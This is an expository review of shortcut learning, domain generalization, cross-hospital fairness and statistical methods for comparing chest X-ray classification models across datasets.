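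*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports this advice. It used networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether that property alone could separate patients with COVID-19 from the others. This worked in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, which suggests that joining collections creates much of the problem. However, a dataset that passes these two checks could still contain telltale markers.

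### Pneumothorax with and without chest drains

A chest drain is a different kind of shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on two groups of images from the ChestX-ray14 test set. All the patients with pneumothorax had drains in one group, and none did in the other.

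Their main measure starts from the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on how common the disease is. They adjusted it for prevalence π:

adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(π)

Guessing gives an AUPRC of about π, so its adjusted score is about 0, while a perfect model scores 1. If 4% of patients have the disease (π = 0.04) and the AUPRC is 0.20, the adjusted score is 0.5.

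Five of the six models scored higher on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, whose AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45. Its result is not evidence of robustness, because a model that cannot detect pneumothorax would score poorly with or without drains.

On MIMIC-CXR, MedCLIP leads MedImageInsight for pneumothorax by 0.11 on the adjusted measure. The benefit from drains varies between models by up to 0.21, which is more than that lead. Two hospitals testing the same models on the same disease could therefore rank them differently just because one X-rays more patients after treatment.

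How strongly the result shows reliance on drains depends on how the patients without pneumothorax were grouped. The existing annotations covered drains only in patients with the disease, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network to find drains in the others. It is unclear from their description whether the first group included patients with drains but no pneumothorax. If it did, a drain could not distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without it in that group, and the higher score would need another explanation, such as larger and more obvious pneumothoraces. Erasing the drain from the same image would avoid this problem, as swapping markers did for COVID-19.

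### Comparing patients with similar histories

A patient's history can act like a shortcut too. Someone with heart failure is more likely to have fluid in the lungs, and the X-ray may reveal the heart failure through a pacemaker or an enlarged heart. To test how well history alone predicts X-ray labels, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, trained text classifiers on discharge summaries from MIMIC-CXR patients' earlier admissions. Without any image, the classifiers predicted the label of a later X-ray with an AUROC of 0.745 for pleural effusion, 0.712 for pneumothorax and 0.592 for pneumonia.

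The researchers used the predictions as each patient's prior risk, then tested a DenseNet-121 in two ways that stop prior risk from predicting the label. In one of these, the matched test, they paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but had almost the same prior risk. AUROC fell significantly for all 13 findings, for example from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion.

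The second test keeps all the patients but gives each one a weight,

w = P(y) / P(y | c)

where y is the patient's label and c is the prior risk. Surprising cases count for more. If 10% of all patients have a finding, a patient who has it despite a prior risk of 2% counts five times, while one with a prior risk of 50% counts as a fifth of a patient. AUROC again fell for every finding, but by less, and significantly for only six of the 13.

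Matching keeps nearly all the positive patients and selects negative patients who resemble them. Many of these negative patients have been ill before, and scars or old drains could make their X-rays hard for any model to read. Some of the large drop for pneumothorax therefore probably comes from harder cases, and Wang and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from reliance on shortcuts. Weighting changes the mix of patients less, but it could understate that reliance because it depends on how well the text classifiers estimate risk.

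The patterns were similar with a ResNet-50, so the study gives no sign that controlling for history changes which network ranks first. It also covers only one hospital, and only patients with an earlier admission.

### Shortcuts that two hospitals share

A second dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. DeGrave and colleagues' datasets contain some shortcuts that work differently between datasets and some that don't. In Dataset II, 58% of the images in the COVID-19 collection are AP views, compared with 5% in PadChest, so an AP view suggests COVID-19. In Dataset I the link is reversed, with 26% in the COVID-19 collection and 40% in ChestX-ray14. A network that learned the link from Dataset II would perform worse on Dataset I, so the external test would expose the shortcut.

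The position of the shoulders differs between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, so relying on it raises a network's score in the external test too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the X-ray view could still do so on the other dataset, with AUROCs of at least 0.949. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut at both. Even the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected disease.

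Chest drains could produce a stable ranking that is wrong for untreated patients. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 60% of patients with pneumothorax already have a drain, as do 5% of the other patients. A model that detects only drains would have an AUROC of 0.775 at both hospitals. A second model that uses the appearance of the lungs, and performs equally well with or without a drain, would score 0.75 at both. The drain detector would rank first at both hospitals, with no performance gap between them. But when pneumothorax patients without drains are compared with all patients who don't have pneumothorax, the drain detector's AUROC is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, and the second model still scores 0.75.

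Adding a third hospital with the same treatment habits would only make the wrong ranking look more reliable. Scoring untreated patients separately would reverse that ranking, even using only images from the first hospital.

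## Training methods for robustness, judged on different hospitals

Networks learn shortcuts during training, so researchers have tried to change the training. Many of their methods use images from several hospitals and are designed to make the network rely on patterns the hospitals share. Claims that one training method is more robust than another need the same checks as claims about architectures. In a comparison of eight methods on four chest X-ray datasets, none of the alternatives consistently beat ordinary training on AUROC at a hospital that supplied no training images. A later study measured fairness instead and found that models that treat patient groups equally at one hospital often don't do so at others.

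### Ordinary training and domain generalization

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the images from all the training hospitals and adjusts the network f to minimise the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the prediction for image xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. The formula does not distinguish a sign of disease from a hospital's text marker, so the network will use whichever lowers the average loss.

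Domain generalization aims at hospitals outside the pool. If R_e(f) is the average loss at hospital e, the goal is to find the network with the smallest value of

max R_e(f), over all hospitals e

including hospitals with no training images. Nobody can calculate this for a hospital they have no data from. Each method therefore assumes that something stays the same across hospitals and trains the network to rely on it. Domain adaptation is an easier task, because the network also trains on unlabelled images from the target hospital.

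These methods had a poor record on everyday images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM on seven image collections. In one collection, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. Across 45,900 trained networks, carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best of the alternatives.

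### How CORAL works

CORAL (correlation alignment) assumes that a network's features should have the same statistics at every hospital. For each batch of training images, it calculates the mean μ of each feature at each hospital. It also calculates the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For two hospitals, A and B, the network then minimises

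classification loss + λ ( ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖C_A − C_B‖² )

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, CORAL is ordinary training.

Suppose a network has only two features. Their means are 0.6 and 0.2 at hospital A, and both are 0.2 at hospital B, so the first part of the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. Each feature has a variance of 1 at both hospitals, but their covariance is 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B. The covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the second part is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The total is 0.48, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.24 to the loss. The network can lower the penalty by dropping features that reveal the hospital, such as overall brightness.

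CORAL's penalty does not use the labels, so it can also suppress real signs of disease. For example, a feature that was 1 for every image with pleural effusion and 0 for every other image would have a mean of about 0.40 on CheXpert and 0.23 on MIMIC-CXR, where effusions are rarer. CORAL would penalise that difference.

An example in *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing background information can do harm. Disease S and age B each take the value +1 or −1, and a measurement D equals S + B plus noise. Age matches disease in 90% of the source patients but only 10% of the target patients. Zhu and colleagues calculate the error rates for the first and last rules below, and the middle rule's error rate follows from the same assumptions.

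| Rule for predicting disease | Error, source patients | Error, target patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age alone | 10% | 90% |
| Measurement alone | 5% | 45% |
| Measurement minus age | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Predicting from age alone is a shortcut, but the only rule that works for both groups uses the patient's age. A network whose features contained no information about age could not do the subtraction that rule requires.

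### Eight methods tested on PadChest

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) treated each chest X-ray dataset as a hospital. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested them on PadChest. For each method, they tried ten random combinations of settings and kept the best network, then repeated the whole procedure five times.

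They chose the best network in two ways, by its AUROC on held-out images from the two training hospitals or by its AUROC on ChestX-ray14. The table gives the mean AUROC on PadChest for a network that predicts eight findings and for one that predicts only pneumonia.

| Method | What it changes | Eight findings, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Eight findings, chosen on ChestX-ray14 | Pneumonia, chosen on ChestX-ray14 |
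| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | Nothing | 0.862 | 0.718 | 0.845 | 0.697 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the loss at the worst training hospital | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.860 | 0.730 |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best at every hospital | 0.857 | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.693 |
| VREx | Penalises the variance of the loss between hospitals | 0.846 | 0.719 | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| RVP | Penalises the standard deviation of the loss between hospitals | 0.847 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 0.725 |
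| IGA | Seeks features that make the label independent of the hospital | 0.794 | 0.639 | 0.780 | 0.643 |
| CORAL | Matches feature means and covariances | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.850 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | Practises transfer between the training hospitals | 0.803 | 0.600 | 0.805 | 0.578 |

CORAL ranks first in both pneumonia columns, while ERM and GroupDRO each rank first in one column for the eight findings. Changing only the task reorders the methods a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues chose networks using the training hospitals, the Spearman correlation between the pneumonia and eight-finding rankings was 0.33, and most of that agreement comes from IGA and MLDG, which are in the bottom two places every time.

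CORAL leads ERM on pneumonia by 0.038 in both columns, but the lead could be chance. ERM's scores varied widely between the five repeats (a standard deviation of 0.053), which makes the standard error of the difference about 0.024. CORAL's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.007 when the model was chosen on the training hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues write that many of the methods did significantly worse than ERM. The evidence is strongest for IGA and MLDG, which scored 0.04 to 0.12 lower in every column. VREx also scored clearly lower in the first column, by 0.016. The other methods' scores on the eight findings are too close to ERM's to tell apart.

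Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on PadChest itself to measure how different it is. These networks scored 0.894 on the eight findings, which was 0.032 higher than ERM. On pneumonia they scored 0.841, which was 0.123 higher than ERM, and CORAL closed about a third of that gap. A hospital with enough labelled X-rays of its own would therefore have got better results by training on them than by using any of the eight methods.

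The size of the shift depended on the task. The study doesn't show how it varies between X-ray hospitals, because Zhang and colleagues held out only PadChest for testing. They chose it because it was the only dataset from outside the US and because earlier work had found it the hardest target. By Pooch and colleagues' scores, however, PadChest was the easiest target for networks trained on each of the other three datasets.

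The training data also limited the methods, which are designed to find patterns that hospitals share. The data came from only two hospitals, both in the US and both with labels from the same kind of program. A pattern present at both, but absent at the Spanish hospital, would therefore be treated as stable. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend training on hospitals that are as diverse as possible.

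### A held-out region that was not really different

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on intensive-care records from over 200 US hospitals, predicting which patients would die in hospital. They trained models on records from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on records from the South, because its patients seemed the most distinct.

Without any training data from the South, ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 there, no worse than a network trained on southern patients (0.852) or one trained on all the regions (0.878). Zhang and colleagues warn that the South was probably not a meaningfully different environment, so these results cannot show which method is more robust.

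The other three regions had about 18,000 patients and the South about 10,800, and this difference could hide a small shift. But adding the southern patients to the training data did not help either, which supports the warning.

Testing on a held-out hospital that is too similar to the training hospitals can also be unfair to domain generalization. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weight λ in the methods that have one, performance in the South fell. A penalty has a downside, and without a real shift it has no benefit to offset that. Training a network on the target hospital's own data, as they did for PadChest, is a simple way to check whether the hospital is different enough.

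### Choosing a network without data from the target hospital

Each method produces many trained networks, because researchers have to try different values of λ and other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among them. They describe three common rules:

- Choose the network that does best on held-out data from the training hospitals.
- Leave out each training hospital in turn, choose the settings that do best on the omitted hospitals, and retrain on all of them.
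- Choose the network that does best on data from the target hospital. They don't accept this as a fair benchmark, because it uses data that should be unavailable.

Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They added an artificial input to the intensive-care networks, a copy of the correct answer that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions but for 90% in the South. A network that relied on this input would do well in training and fail in the South.

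When networks were chosen on the training regions, ERM's AUROC fell to 0.305, far worse than guessing. The seven alternatives scored between 0.317 and 0.400, so some helped but none produced a usable model. Zhang and colleagues then chose networks on a separate group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time. ERM's AUROC rose to 0.678, and the best alternative, IRM, scored 0.733. Changing how networks were chosen made much more difference than changing the training method.

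They recommend choosing a network by its performance on data that resemble those from the place where it will be used. In the artificial test, they had designed the validation group to lie between the training regions and the South, but real hospitals aren't arranged that way. Choosing networks by their performance on ChestX-ray14 instead of on data from the training hospitals lowered the PadChest score in 12 of 16 cases, mostly by small amounts, perhaps because a third US hospital is no more similar to the Spanish one than the training hospitals are.

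### Is the fairest model still the fairest elsewhere?

A hospital may also care whether a model misses disease more often in some groups of patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model that is fairest on its source dataset is also the fairest on others.

They trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. They tested the networks externally on CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, a pneumothorax dataset.

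The fairness gap for a disease is the difference between two groups' false-negative rates, where the false-negative rate is the share of sick patients the model misses. If a network misses 30% of effusions in patients over 80 and 10% in those aged 18 to 40, the gap is 20 percentage points. For "no finding", Yang and colleagues used the false-positive rate, because wrongly calling a patient healthy is the more harmful error.

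Internal gaps between age groups were as large as 30 points. For cardiomegaly, ordinary training left a gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest groups. GroupDRO and DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail.

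Yang and colleagues then correlated internal and external results across the trained networks. For overall AUROC, the correlation was high in every case, so networks that did better on MIMIC-CXR also tended to do better elsewhere. The ranking was much more stable than the one Rafferty and Rajan found, but these networks share one architecture and one source dataset. Random searches over settings also tend to produce some poor networks, which rank low everywhere and raise the correlation.

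Fairness carried over much less reliably. Across the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between internal and external fairness gaps ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative for five combinations and between 0 and 0.5 for three more. The fairest networks on MIMIC-CXR were also the fairest externally for effusion and age, but for pneumothorax, with sex and race combined, fairer networks on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair externally.

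Such a reversal can occur even if two networks respond to a new hospital in the same way. The external gap equals the internal gap plus the difference in how much the two groups' error rates change. Suppose network A misses disease equally often in women and men, while network B misses it 3 percentage points less often in women. At a new hospital, both networks' miss rates rise by 3 points more for women than for men. A now has a gap of 3 points and B has none.

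Yang and colleagues report a real shift of this size. A network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost equal false-positive rates for women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Some of the external gaps may reflect differences between hospitals more than differences between patients. Yang and colleagues appear to have merged the five external datasets into one test set. Based on the sizes and age distributions they list, ChestX-ray14 supplies about 39% of the images of patients aged 18–40 and 1% of those of patients aged 80–100. If a network misses more disease on ChestX-ray14 than on PadChest, it will appear worse for young patients even if age makes no difference within either hospital. The results for race avoid this problem because CheXpert is the only external dataset with race labels, but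 this also means they rest on one external hospital.

### Which selection rule led to the fairest models?

Internal fairness may be an unreliable guide for a hospital choosing a network, so Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only source data. They first discarded networks whose internal AUROC was too far below that of the best ERM network. For each rule, they then measured how much larger the external fairness gap was for the network it selected than for the fairest available network, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute.

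The best rule was to choose the network whose features contain the least information about the patient's group. Researchers freeze each network, train a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from its features, and choose the network whose classifier is least accurate. On average, this rule led to smaller external gaps than choosing the network with the smallest internal gap. Yang and colleagues also compared training methods, taking the internally fairest network from each, and DANN had the smallest average external gap.

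The reported p-values, below 10⁻⁹³ for the selection rule and even smaller for DANN, greatly overstate the certainty. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a p-value much below 10⁻²⁴. Yang and colleagues seem to have applied the test to 1,000 averages made by resampling the same 42 results. Resampling more times would make the p-value smaller without adding data.

CheXpert also accounts for 16 of the 42 combinations, because it has all four labels and all four attributes. SIIM and ChestX-ray14 both come from Bethesda, Maryland, so the five external datasets are less varied than they look. The winning rule needs only source data, but Yang and colleagues used external results to identify it as the best of the eight, so it still needs a test on hospitals that weren't used to choose it.

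### Newer methods

Newer studies often report that a new method beats ordinary training, but they don't show that any one method is consistently best. Each study uses different hospitals and compares different methods, and researchers testing their own method report the largest gains.

Zunaed, Haque and Hasan (2023), in *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model*, randomly change each training image's "style", meaning the average and spread of its pixel values. If these are μ and σ, the altered image is

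x′ = σ′ (x − μ)/σ + μ′

with new random values μ′ and σ′. They alter the network's internal features in a similar way and train it to give the same prediction with and without the changes. After training on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, their method beat the best earlier ones on all three external datasets. AUROC was 0.773 against 0.756 on BRAX, 0.884 against 0.876 on VinDr-CXR, and 0.826 against 0.821 on ChestX-ray14. This is a stable lead, but a small one on two of the three.

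In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) report a larger gain. They held out ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in turn, and their method had an average AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.801 for ordinary training (ERM). Three other domain generalization methods also beat ERM, scoring 0.826 to 0.831. They report only averages over the three held-out datasets, which could hide a reversed ranking on one of them, and they did not include CORAL.

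CIV-DG penalises a network if, among patients of similar age and the same sex, its average error depends on the hospital. This assumes that the hospital affects the image but does not directly affect the label. That assumption is doubtful, because Cohen and colleagues found evidence that hospitals may label the same image differently. A control version that randomised part of the information scored 0.825, so about 60% of the gain over ERM may have little to do with the method's causal reasoning.

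Two other 2026 studies tried to remove information about the hospital from a network's features. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert images, with and without a penalty for features that reveal the hospital. They then trained a pneumonia classifier on labelled ChestX-ray14 images. With the penalty, a simple classifier could identify the hospital with 85.0% accuracy, down from 98.9% without it but still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

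| Pretraining | AUROC on RSNA | AUROC on CheXpert validation images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the penalty | 0.780 | 0.731 |
| With the penalty | 0.724 | 0.800 |

The order reverses, but this is weak evidence of a real change. The scores come from three training runs, and with the penalty the RSNA score had a standard deviation of 0.096. Only eight of the 202 CheXpert images show pneumonia. Neither dataset represents a new hospital, since the RSNA images come from the NIH collection and the pretraining had already used CheXpert images.

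In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested two domain adaptation methods, DANN and CORAL, from ChestX-ray14 to CheXpert, using unlabelled CheXpert images. With DANN, AUROC on CheXpert rose early in training, then fell as the researchers increased the penalty on features that identify the hospital, while with CORAL it was less erratic.

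In the same study, a ResNet-18 pretrained on chest X-rays scored 0.87 on CheXpert, compared with 0.82 for one pretrained on everyday photographs. Neither classifier was trained on CheXpert images. When Bouaziz and colleagues also trained the last block of each network, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85. They have no records of repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

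## How to tell a real change of ranking from noise

Chest X-ray models often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC, and many studies train each model only once. A lead that small can reverse by chance on a second dataset. Researchers can resample patients and retrain the models to estimate how much of a lead at one hospital might be luck. Neither check shows how the lead varies from one hospital to the next. The sample size for a claim about new hospitals is the number of hospitals tested, however many images each one supplied.

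### Hospitals as the sample

Suppose D_h is model A's AUROC minus model B's AUROC, as measured at hospital h. It has three parts:

D_h = Δ + u_h + e_h

Δ is A's lead averaged across all hospitals of interest. The term u_h is how much the true lead at hospital h differs from that average because of that hospital's scanners, patients or labels. The last term, e_h, is the error from testing a limited number of patients. More images from hospital h make e_h smaller but do not change u_h. A test on a million images from one hospital would therefore measure Δ + u_h very precisely but could not separate Δ from u_h.

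An invented example with five hospitals shows what the extra hospitals add. A's leads are 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01, so the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation s is 0.03. With H hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead is

mean ± t · s/√H = 0.02 ± 2.776 × 0.03/√5, or −0.017 to 0.057

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer hospitals. The interval includes zero, so A and B could be equally good on average.

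A hospital choosing between the two models cares more about its own result than about the average. The 95% prediction interval for A's lead at one new hospital is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/H), or −0.071 to 0.111

The next table keeps the same mean and standard deviation and changes only the number of hospitals.

| Hospitals | 95% interval for the average lead | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
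| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| 2 | −0.250 to 0.290 | −0.447 to 0.487 |
| 3 | −0.055 to 0.095 | −0.129 to 0.169 |
| 5 | −0.017 to 0.057 | −0.071 to 0.111 |
| 10 | −0.001 to 0.041 | −0.051 to 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.006 to 0.034 | −0.044 to 0.084 |

The spread s can't be estimated from one hospital, because its formula divides by H − 1. With more hospitals, the interval for the average keeps shrinking, but the prediction interval levels off at about 0.06 either side of the mean, because the hospitals really do differ. If the true mean lead were 0.02, the true standard deviation were 0.03, and the leads followed a normal distribution, B would beat A at about one hospital in four, even though A is better on average.

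These intervals are valid only if the tested hospitals resemble a random sample of the hospitals the claim covers. Public datasets come mostly from large hospitals that chose to release their data, so this is doubtful when the claim includes small clinics. Two datasets from the same hospital, such as ChestX-ray14 and the RSNA images taken from it, count as one.

Part of the spread between hospitals also comes from patient sampling. If each lead in the example has a standard error of 0.01, the true leads vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.03² − 0.01²) = 0.028. If each has a standard error of 0.03, the five results are no evidence that the true lead differs between hospitals.

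### Resampling the patients

Researchers usually estimate the patient-sampling error with a bootstrap. They draw n patients at random, with replacement, from a test set of n, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They score both models on this draw and record the difference. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval for A's lead.

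Scoring both models on the same draw makes the bootstrap paired, which matters because the same patients tend to be difficult for different models. Suppose each model's AUROC has a standard error of 0.015, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across draws. The standard error of the difference is then 0.015 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.0095. A lead of 0.025 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, even though the separate intervals, each about ±0.03, overlap heavily.

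Most chest X-ray studies publish only a separate confidence interval for each model. Fytas et al. and Dong et al. both did this, using 1,000 resamples each. When two models' intervals overlap, the difference between the models could be due to chance, but the overlap does not prove it.

Showing a reversal requires the paired interval to lie above zero on one dataset and below zero on the other. Showing only that a lead has changed is easier. Suppose A leads by 0.03 on the first dataset, with a standard error of 0.010, and trails by 0.01 on the second, with a standard error of 0.015. The lead has fallen by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.018, so the fall is probably real. But A's deficit on the second dataset is smaller than its standard error, so A may still be the better model there.

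Resampling should draw patients rather than images, because several images of one person are not independent. Dong and colleagues resampled images, which would make their intervals too narrow if some patients contributed more than one. They also dropped a finding from the average whenever a resample contained no positive case of it, so when some findings are very rare, the average covers a slightly different set of findings from one resample to the next.

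Even a correctly built interval can be unreliable when the test set is small. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested this using 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks. They drew thousands of artificial test sets from each model's results and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score. Reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the task. Macro-averages required more cases than scores that pool all the decisions first. The classes in these tasks were mutually exclusive, unlike chest X-ray findings, but a macro-average over findings with few positive cases probably has the same weakness.

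They also found that the percentile bootstrap, which uses the middle 95% of the resampled scores as its interval, usually did better than the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the limits of that interval around the measured score.

### Retraining the networks

A bootstrap over patients leaves the trained networks unchanged, but training the same architecture on the same images with a different seed gives a slightly different network. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the images and the starting values of any new layers.

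André and colleagues separate uncertainty about a finished model from uncertainty about a training procedure. A hospital buying a finished model only needs to know that model's uncertainty. A claim that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks also depends on uncertainty about the training procedures, so supporting it requires several training runs of each design.

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the difference between two designs is 0.02 × √(2/m), where m is the number of training runs per design. This is 0.028 with one run and 0.013 with five. Testing at more hospitals does not replace doing more runs, because a lucky seed affects a network's score at every hospital.

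Researchers should measure the variation between runs on the target dataset as well as the source dataset, because it can be large on the target, as it was for DenseNet-121 on children's X-rays. Publishing only the best of several runs hides this variation and favours whichever design had more attempts or more variable results.

### Near-ties, failed models and short lists

Noise alone can make two closely matched models swap places. Suppose model A's true lead over model B is 0.005 at each of two hospitals, and each measured lead has a standard error of 0.01. A will come out ahead 69% of the time at each hospital, so the measured order will differ between the hospitals 43% of the time. With a true lead of 0.02, the order will differ only 4% of the time. If six models are equally good, the top model on the second dataset will differ from the top model on the first five times out of six.

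Setting a threshold for ties before testing, say a difference of 0.01 AUROC, and reporting smaller differences as ties keeps them from being counted as changes of ranking. Model P can then tie with Q, and Q with R, even though P beats R. A table of pairwise differences with their uncertainty intervals shows such cases better than a single ranked list.

Scores near 0.5 need another check. For a model that guesses, the AUROC for one finding has a standard error of

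√((P + N + 1) / (12PN))

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative patients. With 60 positive and 3,000 negative patients this is 0.038, so an AUROC of 0.45 is ordinary bad luck. An AUROC of 0.36 is 3.7 standard errors below 0.5, which is not.

Researchers can check for mismatched labels by scoring every output against every label. If the "pneumothorax" output predicts the cardiomegaly label much better than its own, the columns are probably mixed up. If subtracting every score from 1 gives sensible values, the outputs probably have the wrong sign. A low score can also be genuine, because a model that relies on a shortcut will do worse than guessing at a hospital where the shortcut's correlation with the disease is reversed.

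The ranking should exclude models that still score at chance after these checks, like most of Rafferty and Rajan's MIMIC-trained networks on ChestX-ray14.

With few models, a Spearman correlation between two rankings must also be very high to be distinguished from chance. For two-sided significance at 5%, the coefficient must reach 1 with five models, 0.886 with six, 0.786 with seven and 0.648 with ten. With four models, even identical rankings are not significant. Of the six correlations between datasets in Ghamizi and colleagues' attack study, only the 0.94 reaches the threshold for six models.

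A significant rank correlation shows only that two rankings are related, and a non-significant one does not show that they differ. Researchers can measure how stable a ranking is within one hospital by splitting its test patients at random into two halves and ranking the models on each. If the two rankings correlate at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.6 between hospitals needs no special explanation. The subset comparison in CXR-LT 2026 is useful for this.

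### Tests for several models on several datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is the standard guide to comparing models across datasets. In its tests, the sample size is the number of datasets, and the number of images affects only how reliable each score is.

For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences in performance by size and compares the total ranks of each model's wins. The sign test is simpler but weaker because it only counts wins. With five hospitals, neither test can reach two-sided significance at 5%. If the models were equally good, the probability that one of them would win at all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With six hospitals, the probability of one model winning at all of them falls to 3.1%. Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test lists five wins out of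 five as enough, but that fits a one-sided test.

The t interval in the five-hospital example can exclude zero with fewer hospitals, but only by assuming that the leads are normally distributed, and five numbers are too few to check this. The interval also averages scores across datasets. Demšar thinks such averages are usually meaningless for unrelated problems, but makes an exception for databases on the same disease from different institutions.

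For k models on N datasets, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. Researchers rank the models on each dataset, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks, and then calculate each model's average rank R_j. The test statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4 ]

It is large when some models rank consistently high and others consistently low. If it is significant, a follow-up test looks for the pairs that differ. In the Nemenyi test, two models differ if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

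critical difference = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

where q is a tabulated value that grows with the number of models.

Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143. The Friedman test detects a significant difference among the four, but the Nemenyi test detects none between any two versions, because even the best and worst are only 1.18 apart and the critical difference is 1.25.

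Chest X-ray studies rarely have 14 datasets. With six models on three datasets, the Nemenyi test's critical difference is 4.35, and the largest possible difference is 5. The test could therefore separate two models only if one came first and the other last on almost every dataset. In the attack study, the largest difference in average rank for k = 1 was 4, so the test could not have separated any two of its models.

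Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) note that most textbooks on this kind of statistics recommend comparing average ranks as the follow-up. But with this method, the result for A and B depends on the other models in the study. Suppose A beats B at three hospitals and loses at two. With no other models, their average ranks differ by 0.2. Adding two models that score between A and B at the three hospitals where A wins, and below both at the other two, raises the difference to 1.4, although no score for A or B has changed.

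The Friedman test also cannot detect a reversal. Two models that alternate between first and last place have the same average rank as two that tie on every dataset. A non-significant result may therefore mean that the models are equally good, that their ranking changes from hospital to hospital, or that there are too few datasets to tell. Only the paired intervals on each dataset can distinguish the first two explanations.

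Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are significant on their own, using an extreme case in which A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of these wins, but not all 1,000. Small, non-significant differences are worth publishing because others can combine them.

### How often claims of superiority are within noise

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of those on image classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) included a test for statistical significance.

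The researchers then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. For classification they used accuracy, which required knowing how often both methods were right on the same image. Papers seldom report this, so the researchers assumed 67% of images, a typical value from other medical datasets.

Suppose method A has an accuracy of 75% and method B 74% on 500 images, and both are right on 67% of them. Then A alone is right on 40 images and B alone on 35. The methods tie on the other 425 images. With a lead of 40 to 35, the probability that B is at least as good as A is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, A leads by 320 to 280 and the probability falls to about 5%.

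This example is typical of the field. The median lead in the classification papers was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that telling a lead of 0.01 from noise requires a test set at least eight times as large.

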